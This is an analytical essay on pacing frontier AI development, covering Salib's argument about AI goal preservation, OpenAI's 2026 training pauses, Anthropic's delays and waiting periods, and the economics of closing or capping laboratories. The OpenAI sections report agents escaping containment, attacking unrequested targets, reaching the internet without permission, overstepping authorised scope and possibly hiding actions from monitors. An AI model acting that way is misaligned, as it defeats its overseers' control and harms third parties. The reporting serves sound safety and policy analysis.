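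Salib imagines an AI whose developers reward it for making paper clips, but which comes to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor learns to value casting metal. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal that could have been bent. The first AI cannot simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Modifying itself could also change its goals, and in a shorter forum version of the paper, Salib adds that the changed system would want to keep its new ones.

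He expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. He points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, but only a few can advance AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability if the AI systems could decide.

A superintelligent system might solve alignment. Salib accepts that it could then improve itself safely, and he expects that superhuman systems would probably find a solution before people did. His argument is therefore strongest for systems near human level and much weaker for a superintelligent researcher.

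An exact copy of the system would need no new training and might also have the same goals. Salib replies that such goals will often refer to the system itself, because developers reward an AI for what it does, not for what others do. Two copies would be rivals if each wanted to bend as much metal as possible itself, but they could cooperate if neither cared who bent it. Running the same system on faster hardware changes it even less. Salib considers this relatively low-risk, but it might require building a chip factory, so the system would again depend on physical resources.

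Fear of rivals could instead lead an AI system to improve itself. If another laboratory's system is about to do so, holding back may only leave it weaker than its rival. Salib thinks AI systems might escape such a race more easily than people do, because they could perhaps inspect each other's code and there would be few of them at first. He concedes that people would probably keep building new systems, and that cooperation could break down as the number grew.

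Finally, the system might build its successor because developers trained it to do research, without ever weighing the effect on its own goals. Salib excludes such tool-like systems from his argument, though he considers them a serious danger. Another LessWrong commenter expects developers to have AI do this work as soon as AI is capable of it. Chen and colleagues' agents were already training other models, which fits that expectation but shows little about how a system with lasting goals of its own would behave. Salib supports individual steps of his argument with experiments, but his conclusion is still a prediction, and a weak basis for expecting the research to stop by itself.

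### With and without the laboratory's resources

In a working laboratory, the system would have chips to run on, more chips for experiments, training data and the results of earlier research. Staff would maintain the equipment, and the company would pay for electricity and the next data centre. The system could continue the laboratory's research as fast as those resources allowed.

If the laboratory withdrew its chips and access, a superintelligent researcher would stop working, because it is a program and needs chips to run, whereas a human scientist can still think without a laboratory. With fewer chips, the AI would lose both research labour and experiments, so it could not use one to make up for the other. In the CES formula, cutting both K and L to a thousandth cuts Y to a thousandth, whatever the value of ρ.

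If the chips were withdrawn, another organisation that lawfully held the model's weights, code and research records could continue the work on its own chips. It could start quickly if it already had a large data centre, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that building one for tens of billions of dollars would take two to three years, however intelligent the AI researcher was.

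## OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and what closing a laboratory would do

OpenAI paused part of its research twice in 2026, each time after an AI system escaped the environment meant to contain it. Both pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does them well. Models learn much of their skill at long tasks during RL. This stage is also risky because a model may run code and use tools before anyone knows how it will behave.

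### The first pause and the release of Astra

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume.

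OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, when smaller training runs had already resumed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, the company would not say when the slowdown had begun, so the pause may have started in July.

A second reason for caution was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next planned release. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers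 moved them to safer environments. Axios reported on 10 August that the company still intended to release the model (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer than two weeks. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

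OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions, so they did not delay the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The pause therefore came too late to affect most of the computing behind Astra, and its main effect on research was to delay Astra's successors.

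### The second pause and the model that OpenAI shelved

On 20 September, an internal model used a gap in OpenAI's network filtering to consult an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that the later security changes applied to research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use.

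The pause ended on 1 October, according to a 23 October statement by OpenAI quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on the day of the incident. Outsiders therefore learned about three weeks late that training had resumed. A government or rival whose plans depended on the pause would have needed a faster way to check whether it was still in effect.

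OpenAI used the time to test its defences. Researchers gave teams of agents code and hints to help them try to break out of the research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

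These are OpenAI's own findings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

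On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | July break-in at Hugging Face, then concern about Astra | Unauthorised internet access on 20 September |
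| What stopped | RL training of the latest models intended for release, and many jobs using Astra | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Customer services, and security tests using agents |
| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest RL run | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Releases | GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, after the pause | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

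### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

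The pauses probably reduced OpenAI's progress in capability only slightly. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to Epoch AI's estimates, a laboratory that normally keeps pace with it loses 0.45 points by making no progress for 11 days and 0.58 by making none for 14. Together this is about one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI may have lost less because some of its research continued, or more because its largest run was delayed longer and engineers spent weeks rebuilding systems.

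Some of that effort went into safety. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so it could resume before other research. In its August and September posts, the company did not disclose how many chips it reassigned, but it estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that need more computing.

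This permanent overhead could eventually delay research more than the pauses did. With 20% overhead, 100 chips do the work of about 83. If all research computing needed such monitoring, and the number of chips and amount of labour stayed the same, Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that research would slow by about 8%. Over a year it would lose 29 days, compared with 25 days for the two pauses combined. The real loss is smaller, because the monitoring covers only some of the work.

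According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI also now writes a "safety case" before any frontier RL training run that it expects to improve a model's capabilities substantially. A safety case is an argument that the planned run will be safe. Altman accepted that such measures slow progress but said they were worth it. He also insisted that pacing development does not mean stopping it.

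A company that pauses training may have other uses for the chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A laboratory in that position could use chips from a paused training run to serve more customers and recover some of the money lost to the delay.

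### How far behind the leader everyone else is

A permanent closure would cost the laboratory everything, but the rest of the industry would lose much less. If other companies keep working, closing the leader sets the frontier back only by the time they need to reach the leader's last position:

delay in months = 12 × lead in index points / points gained per year

If the leading laboratory is 2 points ahead and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, closing that laboratory delays the frontier by 12 × 2 / 15, or 1.6 months. If the rivals' pace does not change, the delay is the same whether the closure lasts one year or ten.

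The same lead represents less time when progress is faster. At 30 points a year, a 2-point lead is only 0.8 months. Public scores may also be a poor guide to how long a closure would delay progress, because they leave out unreleased models. If the leader has an unreleased model 5 points above its best public one, and its rivals have nothing comparable, its true lead is 7 points, and the delay at 15 points a year is 5.6 months.

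Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. At 15 points a year, seven months is 8.75 points. If every American laboratory closed and Chinese laboratories continued at the same pace, the frontier would therefore move back by about seven months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average about three months, or 3.75 points, behind. If every company that keeps its weights private closed, the developers of open-weight models would need about three months to catch up. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap and their delays cannot be added together. Both estimates are averages over past years, and the gaps at the end of 2026 may be different.

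### How the rivals' pace would change

These calculations assume that the closed laboratory would have progressed at the same speed as its rivals and that closing it would not affect those rivals. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The table shows how far the frontier would be from its expected level one year after a laboratory with a 2-point lead closed.

| Assumption | Rivals' gain in the year | Frontier compared with no closure |
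|---|---|---|
| The leader would have gained 15 points, and rivals are unaffected | 15 points | 2 points lower |
| The leader would have gained 20 points, and rivals are unaffected | 15 points | 7 points lower |
| Rivals become 10% slower without the leader's work to learn from | 13.5 points | 3.5 points lower |
| Rivals absorb the leader's staff | 17.6 points | 0.6 points higher |
| Rivals absorb its staff and chips | 20 points | 3 points higher |

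In the second row, the closed laboratory was improving faster than everyone else, so its lead would have kept growing, and the delay caused by closing it grows too. After one year the frontier is 7 points lower than it would have been, which is 5.6 months of progress at the rivals' pace. After two years it is 12 points lower, or 9.6 months. This growing delay could matter a great deal if AI research speeds itself up more at the leading laboratory than elsewhere. METR found that Anthropic's pace had almost doubled, but rivals may have sped up as well, so Anthropic was not necessarily pulling away.

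The third row accounts for what rivals learn from the leader by reading its papers, studying its products and hiring people who know its methods. Some developers also train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, so closing the American laboratories could slow Chinese and open-weight developers in particular. Published research may help rivals only modestly today, since leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

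The last two rows assume four laboratories of equal size, one of which closes. If its employees spread evenly among the other three, each gains a third more researchers, which raises its pace by 17% under Greenblatt's rule. If the three laboratories also divide the closed laboratory's chips, their pace rises by a third, and the frontier is back at its expected level in less than five months. After that, the closure has made AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been.

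That is close to the worst case for anyone hoping to slow AI down. New employees need time to become productive, and larger teams duplicate more work. But the chips would already be in working data centres, so rivals could avoid the years that Epoch AI estimates it takes to build new data centres. Laboratories rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which would have good reason to rent them to other customers.

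The closed laboratory's customers would bring rivals money to buy more chips later, but serving them would take chips immediately. OpenAI's halt on new Pro subscriptions suggests that even a leading company can struggle to meet demand for its own models. If the customers moved to rivals before the closed laboratory's chips did, rivals might have to take computing away from research for a while.

A company's voluntary pause is less likely to have these effects, because its staff expect to return to work. Rivals can still use the time. The day after OpenAI announced its first pause, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need for one. But in a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A serious incident at one company can evidently make another more careful,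 which would lengthen the delay.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI came close to losing most of its employees at once. On the 17th, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day. Three days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that both men would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

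Microsoft was unusually well placed to continue the work. It was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. It also had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have built on much of their earlier research. In the table's terms, nearly all the staff would have moved together to a company that already had the chips.

The move never happened, because OpenAI announced within five days that Altman would return, so nobody learned how much the transfer would have delayed research. The signatures are imperfect evidence of what people would have done, because the letter was meant to put pressure on the board and many signatories owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival. Still, the threat was credible enough to matter, and it shows how quickly a rival can offer jobs to the staff of a whole research organisation.

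A government that closed a laboratory to slow AI down would face the same problem. It might forbid other companies to use the laboratory's weights and code, but the laboratory's former employees would keep their knowledge. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. But some employees might choose to leave frontier research. Those who signed the July 2026 letter wanted automated AI development paced, unlike the staff in 2023, who wanted to keep their company going under its old leadership.

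### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to unilaterally pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

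The company reasoned that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The one-laboratory calculation supports part of this argument. In it, a laboratory with a 2-point lead can stop completely for only about seven weeks before its rivals overtake it.

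Critics saw a loss of discipline. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition is also easiest to avoid when competition is fiercest, because in a close race even the leading company can say that its lead is too small for a pause. A fixed promise would have been hard to keep, but outsiders could have seen when Anthropic broke it.

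Slowing the global frontier is also only one reason to pause. OpenAI stopped in September because it could not reliably contain its own models, and the repairs made its research environments safer regardless of what its rivals did. If a model is about to escape from one laboratory, pausing there removes that danger even if the rest of the industry continues at the same pace. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a pause meant to delay superintelligence than against one meant to fix a specific fault.

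OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In the November statement, it complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar rules. Altman had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, although Siddiqui noted that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. Altman had also argued that companies should not wait for legislation before acting.

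The newsletter *Transformer* covered Anthropic's policy change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Within the year, OpenAI had paused twice without any law requiring it. On 30 November, Anthropic also announced a delay. Business Standard reports that it was not a response to any security incident.

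## Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

Before Anthropic's delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been arguing since September for slowing down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

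Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models of the day. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe.

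Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law and described what Anthropic was already doing without one.

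### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

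Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research and development continued. Anthropic moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 more. It also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters that make weights harder to steal, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data.

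The staff transfers could slow research as much as the late training run does. If those transferred made up a tenth of the people working on capabilities, research would slow by about 5.6% under Greenblatt's rule of thumb. That would be a loss of more than two days over six weeks and about 20 days over a year.

The separate 14-day waiting period applies to any model that advances the frontier, but safety, security and alignment work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to keep the feedback loop from running out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

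Amodei proposes a law with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He would also have the agency set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for these thresholds. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not as permanent commitments.

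Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The article still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share sale prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because the company also decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model both safer and more useful.

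Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic has begun working with them. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access promised, partly to protect the laboratories' intellectual property.

### How much delay the measures would cause

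On 1 December, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long these measures would delay two milestones. The project calls the earlier milestone a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a system as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate AI R&D. The later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the "takeoff", the period in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress, SAR would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later. Waiting 60 to 90 days instead would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

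These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a laboratory might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

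Any waiting period also has less effect if a shortage of chips or good judgement limits how much each new model speeds up research, though in that case progress would be slower even without a rule.

### Why a two-week wait can cost more than a six-week delay

When a laboratory postpones a training run but continues its research, the two measures work differently:

1. During the delay, researchers keep improving their algorithms with the help of the existing model.
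2. The late run uses these improvements, so the new model arrives late but is better than it would have been.
3. Part of the research for the following model is also finished by then. The laboratory has lost only the help that the new model would have given during the six weeks.
4. A waiting period begins after training, so the finished model gains nothing from research done during the wait. The laboratory also loses some of the new model's help in every generation, instead of once.

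Suppose a laboratory already uses Model A, and each new model takes 120 days of work, including training, at the speed researchers reach with Model A. Each model makes research 25% faster than the one before. The table shows the day each model is finished.

| Model | No measures | Model B six weeks late | 14-day wait every time | 90-day wait every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 162 | 120 | 120 |
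| C | 216 | 220 | 219 | 234 |
| D | 293 | 297 | 298 | 329 |
| E | 354 | 358 | 363 | 406 |
| F | 403 | 407 | 415 | 470 |
| G | 443 | 446 | 457 | 524 |

With no measures, researchers use Model B at once and finish Model C in 96 days (120 divided by 1.25). With a 14-day wait, they do the first 14 days of work at the old speed and the other 106 at the new one, which takes 98.8 days. Each later model also takes 2.8 days longer, so after five waits Model G is 14 days late.

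The six-week delay causes a much larger setback at first, making Model B 42 days late. But by the time Model B arrives, researchers have done 42 of the 120 days of work needed for Model C. If Model B's late training run can use all of that work, Model B makes research about 35% faster instead of 25%. The remaining 78 days of work then take 58 days, so Model C is less than four days late, and later models fall no further behind.

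The 90-day wait delays Model G by 81 days. As research speeds up, the wait becomes longer than the time between models, so the laboratory finishes Model E before its capability researchers may use Model D. A fixed wait therefore slows a fast feedback loop more than a slow one. This may partly explain why AI Futures expects a longer delay for TED-AI than for SAR. By the time TED-AI arrives, more generations will have passed and AI will be doing all the research.

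The results in the table are close to the AI Futures estimates for SAR, but they do not confirm those estimates, because the 25% is only an illustration. The setback from the late run is also small only if the next run stays on schedule. If Model B's training occupied the chips Model C needed, and Model C also started six weeks late, the setback could be much larger.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if AI Futures is right about the two to three days, since a company that offers its next model six weeks late may lose customers for six weeks while its research hardly falls behind. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches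 notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### The objection that it is far too little

Lifland calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice, but wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026) was much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks the driver has to stop. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait.

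Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He knows this estimate is generous because it assumes that nothing progresses during the waits. If researchers keep working with the previous model during the waits, and each generation speeds up research by 25%, the delay is only about 17 days.

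Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants from the law. He calls it "a first small step" and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The wait could help if people found a dangerous fault within the two weeks, but a fault that takes months to find would pass into the next generation anyway.

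Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Competition makes that reluctance understandable. In the example of one laboratory closing, a 2-point lead lasted about seven weeks, so a leader that alone accepted a two-month setback could lose its lead before it had fully automated its research. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

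Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argues against it. He favours a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. In that case, he argues, the world will depend on AI companies that take alignment seriously, and persuading them and their employees to quit would leave the work to less careful people. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks that people who resign from major laboratories and raise the alarm have an effect.

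Mowshowitz's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how safe the best existing practice is. Amodei believes Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a leading company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe AI cannot be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

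### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics on the other side accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its established companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, made the accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic supported a California law on AI transparency. In August 2026, he compared a proposed body for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that such delays would let China win.

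Sacks answered Amodei's September essay with "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they had good commercial reasons to do so, since customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits. He wrote that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. Anthropic's November measures partly met this challenge, because the company adopted them without a law or an agreement with its rivals, though it still wants a law.

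The second essay drew similar criticism. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei would give officials power to stop AI systems but did not explain who would oversee them. He expects large laboratories with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators belong to a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Sacks had said the same about METR. Such ties are a reason to want evaluators from several independent organisations, but they do not show that a waiting period would favour Anthropic.

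The waiting period would be an odd way for a company to hold back its competitors. The more AI speeds up a developer's research, the more progress that developer loses by waiting, so the rule would slow Anthropic more than others if Anthropic is ahead in automating research. The accusation that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors is more plausible for audits and risk assessments, because a smaller developer would have to pay for them out of a smaller budget.

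Amodei answers that the law should apply only to frontier companies. He also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, whereas Sacks suspects they want a regulator's approval to replace that liability. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Jack Clark had responded to the 2025 accusation by saying that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

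Anthropic's lobbying makes these answers less convincing. Amodei writes that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill by Anthropic, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the company is lobbying for minimal oversight. Such a bill could give Anthropic lighter regulation than its essays recommend, which is a different complaint from Sacks's.

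### What rivals would gain

Google did not slow down while Anthropic waited. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company. A law would bind Google too, but not Chinese developers, so Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most. He wants to protect that lead with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

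If Chinese developers kept their current pace, the 60-to-90-day wait would use up about a third of a six-month lead by the time SAR arrived, and more than half by the time TED-AI did. Much more of a 12-month lead would remain. On AI Futures' estimates, the wait alone would not put China ahead, but a much longer wait might.

Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. It concludes that limits on computing, or on the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delays to public release would narrow the gap less, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. A waiting period protects less against copying,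 because a company may sell a new model while its own capability researchers are still waiting to use it.

It is also unclear how large a lead American policymakers would consider safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could slow down. Several wanted to widen the lead first, but none had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

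## Cutting research computing to a tenth

A waiting period limits which models a laboratory's researchers may use but leaves them all their chips. A government could limit the chips instead. Limiting chips had a much larger effect in simulations run in 2026 with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which also produced the delay estimates for waiting periods. In the median case, a laboratory that lost nine tenths of its research computing during the takeoff progressed about six times more slowly (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

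### What the sixfold figure compares

The comparison starts with two identical laboratories that have just reached the same milestone. One keeps its chips and staff but never adds more. The other drops to a tenth of its research computing and stays there, with equal cuts to experiments, AI researchers and training runs. The slowdown is the time the second laboratory needs to reach the next milestone, divided by the time the first needs.

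Real laboratories keep buying chips, so a capped laboratory would fall further behind them than behind one that had stopped buying. Suppose that each year the computing used for training triples and software becomes ten times as efficient. A laboratory that stops buying chips loses the tripling but keeps the tenfold gain, so it progresses about a third more slowly. A sixfold slowdown compared with that laboratory is roughly a ninefold slowdown compared with one that keeps buying chips.

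The length of the delay depends on how much of the takeoff remains. A sixfold slowdown adds ten years if the laboratory would have needed two more years with its full computing, but only ten months if it would have needed two more months.

### Why progress falls tenfold and then partly recovers

The model measures capability, E, as the total computing a laboratory has put into training, with each unit weighted by the software efficiency at the time. Every year the laboratory adds T × S to this total, where T is the year's training computing and S is software efficiency. The growth rate of capability is therefore

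g = T × S / E

A cut by a factor of k reduces T to T/k. It doesn't change S or E at that moment, because the laboratory keeps its models and its knowledge. Progress therefore immediately slows by the same factor.

After that, g depends on software. It rises if S grows faster than E, because each year's training then adds a larger share to the total, and falls if E grows faster. With a fixed number of chips, g settles where capability and software grow at the same rate.

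Software follows the growth law used for fully automated research. Its growth rate is research effort divided by S^β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let m be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and N the final slowdown. Three steps give N when both laboratories are at the same level of capability:

1. The cut laboratory trains with k times less computing but progresses only N times more slowly, so its software must be k/N times as efficient as the other laboratory's.
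2. Its software grows m times more slowly because of the lost research effort, and a further (k/N)^β times more slowly because it has already used up more of the easy ideas. So N = m × (k/N)^β.
3. Solving for N gives

N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

If k is 10, m is 4 and β is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. Suppose a laboratory with uncut computing progresses at a rate of 100. The cut immediately lowers the other laboratory's rate of progress to 10, while its software still grows at 25. Better software makes training more productive, so progress speeds up, but new ideas become harder to find, so software growth slows. The two rates meet at about 16% of the uncut laboratory's rate of progress at the same capability. By then the cut laboratory's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the uncut laboratory's was at that capability.

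If β is very large, the laboratory can find almost none of the extra ideas it needs to make up for the missing chips, and N approaches the full factor of 10. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, so the laboratory can make up completely for its smaller training runs, and only the fourfold loss of research effort remains.

The table shows the slowdown from a tenfold cut for other values.

| Fall in research effort (m) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
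|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 times | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 times | 6.0 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row shows that a laboratory recovers only if its research effort falls by a smaller factor than its computing. A fourfold fall in effort is plausible if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, since a laboratory drops its least useful experiments first. This corresponds to a λ of 0.6 in the growth law.

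The simulations give results close to the formula's. With the other settings at their medians, the slowdown was between 5.2 and about 6 whenever the cut came during the takeoff, and about 5 when it came two years before AI could fully automate coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, followed by how much software progress depends on computing for experiments. The modellers based their estimate of this dependence, m, on the opinions of AI researchers they polled. Ho and Whitfill have proposed a trial that could measure it by assigning computing budgets to researchers at random.

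### Why past training should not gain from new software

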